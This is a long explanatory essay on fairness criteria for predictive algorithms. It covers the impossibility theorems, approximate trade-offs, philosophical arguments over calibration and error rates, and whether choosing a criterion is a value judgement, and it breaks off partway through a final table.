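In the two-group example, suppose the model flags 80 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives in each group. In group A, 80 per cent of the flagged people and 20 per cent of the others are positive, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are calibrated for that group. In group B the figures are 50 per cent and about 6 per cent, so the calibrated scores are 0.5 and about 0.06. Flagging everyone who scores 0.5 or more, regardless of group, also satisfies equalised odds.

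This only works for some cut-offs. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores with a cut-off of c if, in each group, the share of positives is at least c among the people flagged and below c among the rest. In the example, the cut-off must be above 0.2 and at most 0.5. More informative data widen the range of possibilities.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores with a cut-off of 0.54 and removed the disparity in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender using a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables, equalising only true positive rates. A lender concerned only with accuracy would approve 79.5 per cent of creditworthy applicants with more than a secondary education and 66.1 per cent of those without. With the adjusted scores, it approved 72.7 per cent of both groups, and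 its losses rose by about 3 per cent. Deleting the sensitive variables instead reduced the two groups' approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 per cent and raised losses by 14 per cent.

The method's drawbacks are that it randomises some people's scores and can't achieve predictive parity. In the two-group example, a flag is right 80 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent in group B.

### Settling for nearly equal

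The proofs discussed so far concern exact equality, which few practitioners would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How close scores can come to meeting all three in practice depends heavily on the gap in base rates.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that two groups could have under different limits on the gap between them. Allowing differences of up to 10 points instead of none increased the number from 3,640 to 199,314. They conclude that a 5-point tolerance is workable when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Base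 rates near 50 per cent allow the most combinations.

Chouldechova's equation shows why the size of the gap in base rates matters. Suppose PPV is 82.5 per cent in group A and 77.5 per cent in group B, the largest difference that a 5-point tolerance allows. If the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, a model can find 80 per cent of the positives in both groups and have false positive rates less than 2 points apart. If they are 50 and 20 per cent, as in the example, a model can keep the false positive rates within 5 points only by finding no more than 38 per cent of the positives in group A and 43 per cent in group B, which makes it much less useful.

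Bell and colleagues then turned to real data, using 16 prediction tasks from five datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and a US census survey. They examined 32 combinations of a task and a protected attribute. For each, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to flag, with 30 per cent of the flags wrong, that kept all three rates close across groups. It found such a set in 29 of the 32 cases. One of the three failures was the German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones.

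This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program had access to everyone's label when it chose whom to flag. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that makes such choices is a separate problem. Some of the solutions would also be of little use. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, the base rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, yet the program succeeded when it flagged between 5 and 10 per cent of patients. If it flags 5 per cent and 30 per cent of those flags are wrong, it misses about 94 per cent of the patients with a positive label, so the false negative rates for women and men are close only because both are so high.

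Smola and Smola give an exact lower limit on the combined violation of demographic parity and equalised odds. The gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). On ProPublica's counts, this minimum is about 3.5 points for COMPAS, but the actual total is 45, so the conflict between these two criteria explains very little of the COMPAS disparity. The real obstacle is predictive parity, because if white defendants had had the same error rates as Black defendants, their PPV would have been 51 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for Black defendants.

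Dai and Xiao want developers to keep contradictory metrics and agree on a tolerance for each, mainly because each metric represents a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping a metric removes that view from the evaluation. They ran no experiments. They cite Bell and colleagues as evidence that the approach is practical, but say that study covered 18 datasets when it covered five. The proposal seems sensible where base rates are close. But somebody has to set the tolerances, and allowing a gap of 5 points in false positive rates and 20 in PPV favours one view of fairness much as choosing a single metric would.

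### When people respond to the rule

The theorems treat base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) ask what happens if people can change their behaviour in response to the model, as taxpayers might. In their setting, a positive label means a person complied with a rule, and a flag is a favourable decision, such as a decision not to audit them.

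Suppose a favourable decision is worth r to someone. Complying raises their chance of getting one from FPR to TPR, so they will comply if the burden of doing so is less than r × (TPR − FPR). An institution can therefore equalise the error rates across two groups, adding some randomness to the decisions if necessary, and then adjust r for each group until both comply at the same rate. The base rates are then equal, so equalised odds and predictive parity no longer conflict. This approach changes what people do, whereas resampling a dataset changes only the base rates in the records.

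However, r may have to differ between groups, so that the same decision brings one group a larger reward or a heavier penalty. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other would comply without any incentive, and costs are higher across the board in the second group. Equal stakes can't equalise compliance there, so the second group needs a bigger reward. In another example, costs vary more widely in the first group, and a large enough reward, the same for both groups, brings compliance to 84 per cent in each. In a third, the only way to equalise compliance with equal stakes is to punish people for complying, which lowers compliance to 16 per cent in both groups.

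This uses the exception for equal base rates, so the theorems still hold. Penn and Patty say it suits ongoing choices such as tax compliance but doesn't apply to past crimes or medical diagnoses, where no incentive can change the label.

### Longer checklists

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria is enough to capture fairness, even when base rates are equal. Their theorem covers criteria that compare the average of some function of people's records across two groups. Demographic parity is one, since it compares the average of a function that is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every criterion on the list, but it will still fail another of the same kind.

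The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model passes a criterion if the arrow has no length in that direction. Any finite list of criteria leaves some directions unchecked, so if the groups differ and the model passes every criterion on the list, the arrow must have some length in an unchecked direction.

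The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on fairness than Smola and Smola suggest. The criterion that fails may have nothing to do with what the model does. If a dataset records height, for example, then "men and women have the same average height" is a criterion in this sense, and every model fails it. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that a finite list of criteria can suffice when the data take only finitely many values. In their experiment with the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after just two criteria, though they had chosen these mathematically to capture as much variation as possible.

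### Incompatible statistics and incompatible demands

Green and Hu's *The Myth in the Methodology* criticises machine learning researchers for defining fairness through statistical metrics when the questions at stake are political and ethical. This criticism leads to an objection to the usual reading of the impossibility results, which is that fairness makes incompatible demands. The theorems show that certain statistics can't all be equal across groups at once. The usual reading follows only if fairness requires each of those statistics to be equal, which no theorem establishes.

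The objection seems right, and the people who proved the theorems were mostly careful on this point. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that almost any risk scores will be open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", which leaves open whether those criticisms are sound. The popular phrase "the impossibility of fairness" goes further than either. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) explains the phrase as an incompatibility between mathematical definitions, but still treats that incompatibility as a real technical limit on attempts to achieve justice with algorithms.

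That limit holds despite the objection. If base rates differ, an agency can't deliver both equal error rates and equal PPV unless its model never flags anyone wrongly. The mistakes also affect particular people, whatever fairness requires. In the two-group example, raising group B's false positive rate to match group A's means inspecting 120 more honest people. Lowering group A's rate by flagging fewer people means missing 300 more who have underpaid. Someone who rejects every statistical criterion of fairness still has to choose between these outcomes or find another way to run the inspections.

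Given these theorems, anyone who thinks that equalised odds and predictive parity are both strict requirements of fairness must accept that, wherever base rates differ, practically every fallible predictor is unfair, including every human judge who sometimes flags the wrong person. Otherwise they must give up one of the requirements, and the choice of which one does not follow from the theorems.

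## Does fairness require one criterion rather than another?

Predictors that sometimes make mistakes usually can't satisfy all the criteria at once, so philosophers have asked which criteria fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden argues that it requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. If so, the impossibility theorems pose no dilemma for fairness.

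### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.
2. Predicting each person's coin flip from the bias printed on the coin is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate all eleven of the criteria on Hedden's list except calibration within groups.

In the example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, without using any information about the person's room.

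Room A has 12 people with coins of bias 0.75 and 8 with coins of bias 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins of bias 0.6 and 10 with coins of bias 0.4. Suppose the coins in each group land heads exactly as often as their biases imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do, so half of the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
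|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated, since 75 per cent of people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and so on for the other scores. Every other comparison between the rooms fails. The base rates are equal, so they can't be the cause. The rooms differ because room A's coins have biases far from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. Room B's coins all have biases close to 0.5, so the same rule makes twice as many mistakes there.

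Hedden is asking about unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to. An interviewer who rejects people for poor eye contact may treat them unfairly, but if eye contact is unrelated to group, the unfairness isn't of this kind. In the coin example, nobody's room affects their prediction. Hedden therefore thinks the unequal error rates involve no unfairness of this kind, not even a small amount that something else outweighs.

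### Are rooms like social groups?

One counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness in every possible case. But fairness could still require it of tools that judge people in a society with a history of discrimination. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that such context-dependent norms may matter more than universal ones.

Someone might also object that the coin predictor is only trivially fair, since nothing depends on its predictions. Hedden replies that this still concedes the predictor is fair. If unfairness appears once people act on the predictions, he argues, it would seem to lie in their decisions. He adds that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, for example when someone assumes that a Black guest at a club works there. He also says we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without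 making them unfair. Lazar and Stone disagree with this last point because they think the example starts to look less fair if the game is repeated with real benefits and burdens, and even less fair against a background of injustice.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a different objection, developed with three colleagues. You can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but you can't do the same with a defendant. Machine learning predictions about a person have to rely on data about other people, so Hedden's example may not apply to them. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies that the example is easy to repair. Suppose all coins from the same factory run have the same bias, and the labels come from past flips of other coins in the run. The predictor now relies on data about other coins and still seems fair.

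This answers the objection as stated, but the repaired labels still give each coin's true chance, which real risk scores rarely do. To see why that matters, suppose instead that each room has 100 people and the mix of coins room A had before, 60 with a bias of 0.75 and 40 with a bias of 0.125. In room B, however, the labels are so worn that the predictor can only divide the room into two halves, one with 38 high-bias and 12 low-bias coins, and the other with 22 high-bias and 28 low-bias coins. On average, 60 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second will get heads, so scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are calibrated.

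Every rate in the table is the same as in Hedden's case, but room B now does worse because the evidence about its members is worse. In room B, 12 of the 40 people with low-bias coins are predicted to get heads, while nobody with such a coin in room A is. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either.

Lazar and Stone's principle does distinguish the two predictors. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Hedden's predictor passes because no further information would help it predict how room B's coins will land. The predictor with worn labels fails if the people in room B are a disadvantaged group and someone could clean the labels. Lazar and Stone mention exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with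 lighter skin as the norm.

The philosopher Grant has a similar worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans, so poor people who would repay have trouble showing it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) go further in *Proceed with Caution*, arguing that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust against a background of structural injustice.

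Hedden accepts that race differs from room membership, since race has been a basis of oppression and influences the features that models use. He offers a second version of the example, in which people acquire their features through an unfair process and then go to rooms at random. The predictor still doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. That seems true, but the random assignment again removes the link between group and features that worries the critics.

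### Fair predictions and fair uses

Much of Hedden's case depends on separating predictions from what people do with them. He compares a predictor to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, rather than expect one policy to address both traffic and inequality. Officials could likewise keep a fair predictor and change the thresholds for action, or the social conditions behind the scores. Hedden admits these remedies may be politically impossible or beyond a developer's control. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

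Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar distinction. Hellman considers calibration ill-suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how we act.

Lazar and Stone also separate predictions from decisions, but think moral standards apply to both. If we judged a prediction by the decisions it leads to, using it to justify those decisions would be circular. They also worry that engineers who adjust predictions to promote their own idea of a just society would bypass the democratic process. They suggest testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the final choice to people with the authority to make it. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly separates procedural fairness from distributive justice.

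Setting aside how a score will be used puts equalised odds at a disadvantage, though. Calibration can be assessed without a cut-off, but equalised odds compares error rates, which need one, and the best cut-off depends on what will happen to the people above it.

### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

The coin example can't show whether fairness requires calibration, because the labels give the true chances and so guarantee that the scores are calibrated. Hedden recognises that meeting the criterion in this example isn't an argument for it, and he gives a separate argument. If scores weren't calibrated, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that this argument may justify only Chouldechova's weaker version of calibration.

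Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, a model's scores are calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Among people with a score of 8, the outcome occurs for 80 per cent of white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but for 92.5 per cent of men and 67.5 per cent of women. Emily, a white woman of 20 with a score of 8, has a risk of 80 per cent if it is estimated from her race or age, but 67.5 per cent if it is estimated from her sex. Whether a rule that turns away everyone with a risk of 80 per cent or more applies to her depends on which group is used.

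We can't answer this from the calibration figures, because they don't show which of Emily's groups to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The scores may become more accurate if we calibrate them for more groups, including combinations such as young white women, but that doesn't solve the problem. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, since for any other predictor we can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

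That group is rather artificial, because nobody could pick out its members in advance. But Emily's case is ordinary, and it leaves Hedden with a difficult choice. If fairness requires calibration within every group, almost every real predictor is unfair. If it requires calibration only within certain groups, someone has to say which ones and justify the choice on grounds other than statistics.

Hedden could reply that he is only concerned with people being treated unfairly because of their group. Hu answers that a model usually combines many facts about Emily rather than scoring her as a woman or as a white person, and a calibration figure can't show whether her sex was the reason for a mistake. This undermines the popular justification for calibration, that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. It doesn't prove that calibration is irrelevant to fairness, and Hu allows that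 it might have some other justification.

### Who can complain about unequal error rates?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates in themselves have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two sections of a course, where each paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

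The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly to A papers, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrongly to A papers. Section 1 has 20 A papers and section 2 has 10, so 10 per cent of the A papers in section 1 get a B, compared with 40 per cent in section 2. Filbert, whose A paper in section 2 got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in section 1.

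Long agrees that Filbert got the wrong grade, but denies that the marking was unfair to section 2. The teacher would have marked the same paper in the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long's general principle is that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair.

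In Long's view, fairness depends on the threshold for acting, which should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. In a simple version, where correct decisions count as zero, a wrongful detention does harm *a* and a wrongful release does harm *b*. Detaining someone is then better on average if their risk is above

a / (a + b)

If a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold for detention is 80 per cent. Long accepts that the threshold could differ between groups if, for example, detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. But the reason for the difference would be the extra harm, not the false positive rates.

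He thinks calibration matters for the same reason. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 per cent risk for white defendants but only a 60 per cent risk for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score is then twice as likely to be detained wrongly, just as if the judges had openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

Long suspects that equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If 150 people are eligible for a trip and there are 120 places, everyone should have the same 20 per cent chance of missing out. But a lottery like this works only because we know who is eligible. A judge doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, and so can't hold a lottery among them.

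The argument works for Filbert because the evidence about him would be the same in either section. It works less well for the worn labels. Someone in room B with a low-bias coin has a good reason to prefer room A, where they would never be predicted to get heads. Long could say that their real complaint is about inaccuracy, since he accepts that people can object to a procedure that exposes them to unnecessary risk of error. That seems right, but they might never have discovered the inaccuracy without comparing false positive rates.

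Others have tried to keep the idea that people should face equal risks of error while avoiding the counterexamples. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) finds that a simple version of this idea gives the wrong answers in some common cases, such as when the protected characteristic influences the feature the model uses. It proposes a version that accounts for such causal influences.

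### Could an uncalibrated system be fair?

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we already accept uncalibrated judgements in hiring. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 90 per cent of unqualified applicants, whatever their sex.

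The committee considers 194 men qualified and is right about 162, or 84 per cent. It considers 66 women qualified and is right about 18, or 27 per cent. A favourable verdict is therefore much weaker evidence that a woman is qualified than that a man is, but the error rates are equal, and changing the name on an application would not change the verdict. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would see no unfair bias here. If so, we have to explain why uncalibrated scores would be unfair in sentencing, or give up the claim that they are. He tentatively favours allowing adjustments that equalise error rates in some cases, even when this worsens calibration.

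Strictly speaking, the committee violates predictive parity, which Hedden doesn't require either. But if we treat "qualified" and "not qualified" as two scores, even the weaker version of calibration fails, so the example counts against calibration. A committee that reported how confident it was about each applicant might be a better test. Loi and Heitz, who take fairness to mean non-discrimination, also reject calibration as a general requirement.

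Fleisher gives an example in which a city wants to protect children from lead paint. Removing the paint costs little compared with the harm of missing a house, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores therefore aren't calibrated, but nobody has been treated unfairly.

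A defender of calibration could reply that the 10 is a decision to treat every house, and that the city could have kept calibrated risk estimates and still treated every house. A similar reply applies to Fleisher's affirmative action example, in which a college raises the scores of Black applicants. The college could instead leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for them. So the force of these examples depends on whether we should judge predictions separately from decisions.

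### Tracking base rates and matching people

The philosopher Eva also denies that calibration is necessary. In an example Hu discusses, an insurer gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 1/20 and drivers with bad credit a score of 1/10. Among those who score 1/20, the accident rate is 3/80 for young drivers and 1/40 for old ones, so the score is relatively harsh on old drivers. Among those who score 1/10, it is relatively generous to them. Eva thinks the errors offset each other, so the insurer is fair to both age groups. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit. She also thinks it is unfair to divide young drivers by credit when it doesn't predict their accidents.

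Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. It rests on the idea that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must correspond to a difference between the groups themselves.

Suppose a lender scores borrowers' risk of default by postcode alone. In a poor postcode, 20 per cent of borrowers in each group, Black and white, default, and the lender gives them all a score of 0.6. In a rich postcode, 10 per cent of each group default, and everyone gets a score of 0.1. These scores satisfy the weaker version of calibration, because a given score means the same default rate for both groups. But if 80 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants live in the poor postcode, their average scores are 0.5 and 0.2, a difference of 30 percentage points. Their actual default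 rates are 18 and 12 per cent, a difference of 6 points. The scores therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups and violate base rate tracking, which requires the difference in average scores to match the difference in default rates.

Scores that satisfy the stronger version of calibration always pass Eva's test, since their average in each group is the base rate. The test also has counterexamples. The lead paint system fails it because every house gets the same score although the risks differ. Fleisher also cites an example from Grant in which a lender overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so far below the cut-off that they all still get their loans.

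In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to ease the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he would apply both criteria to matched pairs of people who differ only in their group. If the matching works, the matched groups should have similar base rates, which removes the main source of the conflict.

Fleisher doubts that real data will often meet the assumptions that matching requires. Some people may have no match. In Hedden's original example, nobody in room A has the same coin as anyone in room B, so there would be no matched pairs to compare. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to counterfactual fairness also applies to matching, because having a low income may be part of what it is to belong to a racial group.

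### Requirements and warning signs

These disagreements are partly about whether a criterion is constitutive or evidential. A constitutive criterion is part of what fairness is, so violating it is unfair in itself. Violating an evidential criterion only gives us reason to suspect unfairness. Hedden treats calibration as constitutive, if any criterion is, but accepts that violating the others may be evidence of a problem. Eva argues that fairness requires base rate tracking, and Grant argues that it requires a version of equalised odds.

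Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, compared with about 0.8 among white defendants. One possible explanation is that somebody cared less about wrongly flagging Black defendants. But the ratio also depends on the base rates and on how risks are spread within each group. In the coin example, it is 3 to 1 in room A and 4 to 4 in room B, although the predictor uses the same cut-off for everyone.

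According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. In their view, unequal error ratios are prima facie evidence that the decision-maker doesn't, so an investigation of those ratios should look for unequal concern.

Fleisher extends the evidential view to all the statistical criteria. Whether a violation is evidence of unfairness in a particular case depends on what people know about the system and its setting. This explains why each criterion seems compelling in some examples and irrelevant in others. It also means that passing a test is weaker evidence of fairness than developers may hope, especially if they trained the model to pass it. For example, Fleisher describes a college that chooses white applicants carefully and Black applicants at random, but happens to have equal false positive rates for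 the two groups.

The evidential view seems to me the most plausible of those discussed here, because every criterion has convincing counterexamples or depends on a disputed choice of groups. But it doesn't define unfairness, so we still need an account of what the statistics are evidence of, such as unequal care or avoidable error.

Philosophers disagree about whether history matters to a predictor's fairness. Hedden and Eva think we can assess fairness without considering how the groups came to differ. Lazar and Stone, Grant, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think we can't, at least where the differences result from injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) examines the related question of whether a prediction's value as evidence depends on structural injustice.

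### What the views would ask of a dataset

These philosophers mostly write about predictors, but their views have different implications for people who build datasets.

| View | What curators would need |
|---|---|
| Hedden: calibration may be required | Outcomes and group membership for enough people at each score |
| Long: thresholds should reflect harm | The same, plus evidence of how much each kind of mistake harms each group |
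| Lazar and Stone: avoidable underperformance is unjust | Better data on disadvantaged groups, and an explanation of any gap in performance |
| Hellman, Babic and Johnson King: error ratios are evidence | Counts of both kinds of mistake in each group, along with the base rates |
| Eva: scores should track base rates | A reasoned choice of groups and reliable base rates for them |
| Beigang: compare matched people | Enough detail about each person to find a match in the other group |
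| Hu: people belong to many groups | Results for combinations of groups, without a claim that scores mean the same for everyone |

Nearly all of these criteria require curators to record group membership, even if the model never uses it. Hedden gives a case in which the model would have to use it too. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin of bias 0.1 and everyone in room B has one of bias 0.3. A predictor must then use the room to give calibrated scores. If fairness also required predictors to ignore group membership, no predictor could be fair here. Hedden would rather give up that requirement than calibration. Curators can sometimes avoid the choice by collecting more information about each person.

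More information about individuals would also help to distinguish Hedden's original rooms from the rooms with worn labels. The scores, outcomes and error rates are the same in both cases, so a curator would have to examine the coins themselves to tell whether room B's coins were hard to predict or its labels were hard to read.

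## In what sense choosing a criterion is a value judgement

Suppose a tax agency uses the model from the two-group example. It can keep its flags equally reliable in both groups, or it can give honest people the same chance of a visit whichever group they belong to. To do both, it would have to stop making wrong flags altogether, or catch a much smaller share of the people who underpay in group A than in group B. People often call a choice like this a value judgement, and the argument for doing so goes roughly as follows:

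1. More than one fairness criterion has some moral claim on the people who build or test a system.
2. Those criteria can conflict, and when base rates differ they usually do.
3. Each criterion protects the interests of different people.
4. Nobody can rank the criteria from the data or the mathematics alone.
5. So whoever selects one criterion puts some people's interests ahead of others'.

Hedden would reject the opening premise, since he thinks fairness requires none of the statistical criteria except perhaps calibration. But that is also a moral position, which he defends with moral arguments. The premise is also fairly minimal, because even someone who treats all the criteria only as warning signs has to decide which warnings to look for. An agency that checks only the reliability of its flags won't notice that honest people in group A are four times as likely to get a visit.

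The premise about ranking needs more support. Chouldechova's equation shows the trade-off between wrong flags and missed cases under each option, but the rates alone can't determine which trade-off is acceptable. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* why more data may not help. They build on a framework that separates people's potential, the abilities they develop, the measurements of those abilities, and the model's predictions. In hiring, these might be a person's potential to learn a job, their actual knowledge of it, their years in similar work, and their predicted appraisal score.

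If men in a dataset have more years of experience than women, the women may have had fewer chances to learn the job, or they may have learned it just as well some other way. The dataset records only the years, so a curator has to look elsewhere for the cause. Even knowing the cause isn't enough to decide what is fair if, as Weerts and colleagues think, fairness also depends on what people have a moral claim to receive.

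### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science make a similar argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, notes that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thinks statisticians make the same judgement when they choose a significance level, such as the common 5 per cent.

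The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including how scientists classify their data. *Inductive Risk* ranks the argument among the strongest challenges to the ideal that scientific inference should be free of values.

Choosing the cut-off for a risk score is a straightforward case of inductive risk. When ProPublica counted medium COMPAS scores as flags, it accepted more wrong flags in return for fewer misses. Long's formula for the cut-off makes the same trade explicit by assigning a weight to each kind of mistake.

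Choosing a fairness criterion is a further step. Compare the model from the two-group example with another that makes the same number of mistakes of each kind but spreads the wrong flags differently:

| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in group A (500 honest people) | 100 (20%) | 54 (about 11%) |
| Wrong flags in group B (800 honest people) | 40 (5%) | 86 (about 11%) |
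| Missed cases in groups A and B | 100 and 40 | 100 and 40 |
| Total mistakes | 280 | 280 |
| Positive predictive value in groups A and B | 80% and 80% | 88% and 65% |

The original model satisfies predictive parity, and the alternative almost exactly satisfies equalised odds. If the agency knows how bad a pointless inspection is compared with a missed underpayment, and counts each the same whoever is involved, it has no reason to prefer either model. It still has to decide whether it matters who bears the mistakes, and Rudner's argument doesn't cover that decision.

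### Consequences, reasons and subjectivity

Calling the choice of criterion a value judgement can mean that the choice has moral consequences, that it needs moral reasons, or that it is subjective. These claims are different but easy to confuse.

A choice can have moral consequences without needing much moral reasoning. Patients' lives may depend on which of two thermometers a hospital picks, but once everyone agrees that the thermometer should be accurate, testing both will settle the matter. Choosing a fairness criterion is different because the options help different people. Even with a complete list of who gains and who loses, the tax agency would also need a moral reason to choose one model over another.

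The choice can be a value judgement without being subjective in the sense that one answer is as good as another. Rudner quotes a textbook in which the statistician Jerzy Neyman calls the question of which error matters more "a subjective matter". Rudner himself concluded that scientists should state their value judgements precisely and examine them, since ignoring them leaves part of scientific method out of control.

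In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) show how one could justify choosing a metric. They begin with the purpose a concept such as fairness serves, choose the specific conception that best serves this purpose in the given setting, and then look for a metric that captures that conception. Their main example is a bank that uses a model to approve loans. A positive prediction means the applicant gets the loan, so a false positive is a loan to someone who can't repay it.

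Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take the conception from the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. They then use simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which a lender aimed for demographic parity as well as accuracy. To equalise approval rates, the lender gave disadvantaged groups many loans they couldn't afford. In a substantial number of runs, the damage from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access. Since bad loans do borrowers the most harm, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that the lender should equalise false positive rates and ideally keep them low.

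Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's argument is open to at least two objections. First, they take Rawls's theory from earlier work by Buijsman, which, as they admit, appealed to the theory's influence without defending it. Second, Rawls's principle is about how well off the worst-off are, not equality. A bank could equalise its false positive rates by making more bad loans to the advantaged group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that if equal rates don't serve the disadvantaged group best, the bank should look directly at that group's financial position.

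But being able to find these weak points counts against calling the choice subjective. Someone who disagrees can dispute the simulations, the use of Rawls or the step from his principle to the metric. Some disagreements will remain. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also discuss two ways of treating like cases alike in insurance. Everyone in a group could share the risks equally, as in much health insurance, or only people facing similar risks could share the costs, as in car insurance. Choosing between them means deciding how much solidarity policyholders owe one another, and people can give reasons for either choice.

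According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars of algorithmic fairness often talk past one another because they haven't clarified what they take fairness to require. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler (2026), in *How is fairness measured in practice?*, note that many articles correctly say no single definition of fairness covers every situation, but then give no reason for the one they use, as if all definitions were equally valid. They argue that the lack of a universal definition makes it more important to justify the one you choose.

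The conflict between fairness criteria gives no special support to the general view that all moral judgements are subjective, though someone might still hold that view.

### Does the context settle it?

Choosing a criterion may be easier once we know what the system is for, since tax inspections and tutoring seemed to call for different criteria. Several researchers have turned this idea into flowcharts. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents the Fairness Compass, a decision tree with nine decision points that was developed at the insurer AXA. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) uses twelve questions. The table below sorts the questions from both by whether facts could answer them.

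| Question | Asked by | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want to assess the data or the predictions? | Barr and colleagues | Practical |
| What type of model is it, and does it produce scores or labels? | Both (model type only in Barr and colleagues) | Factual or practical |
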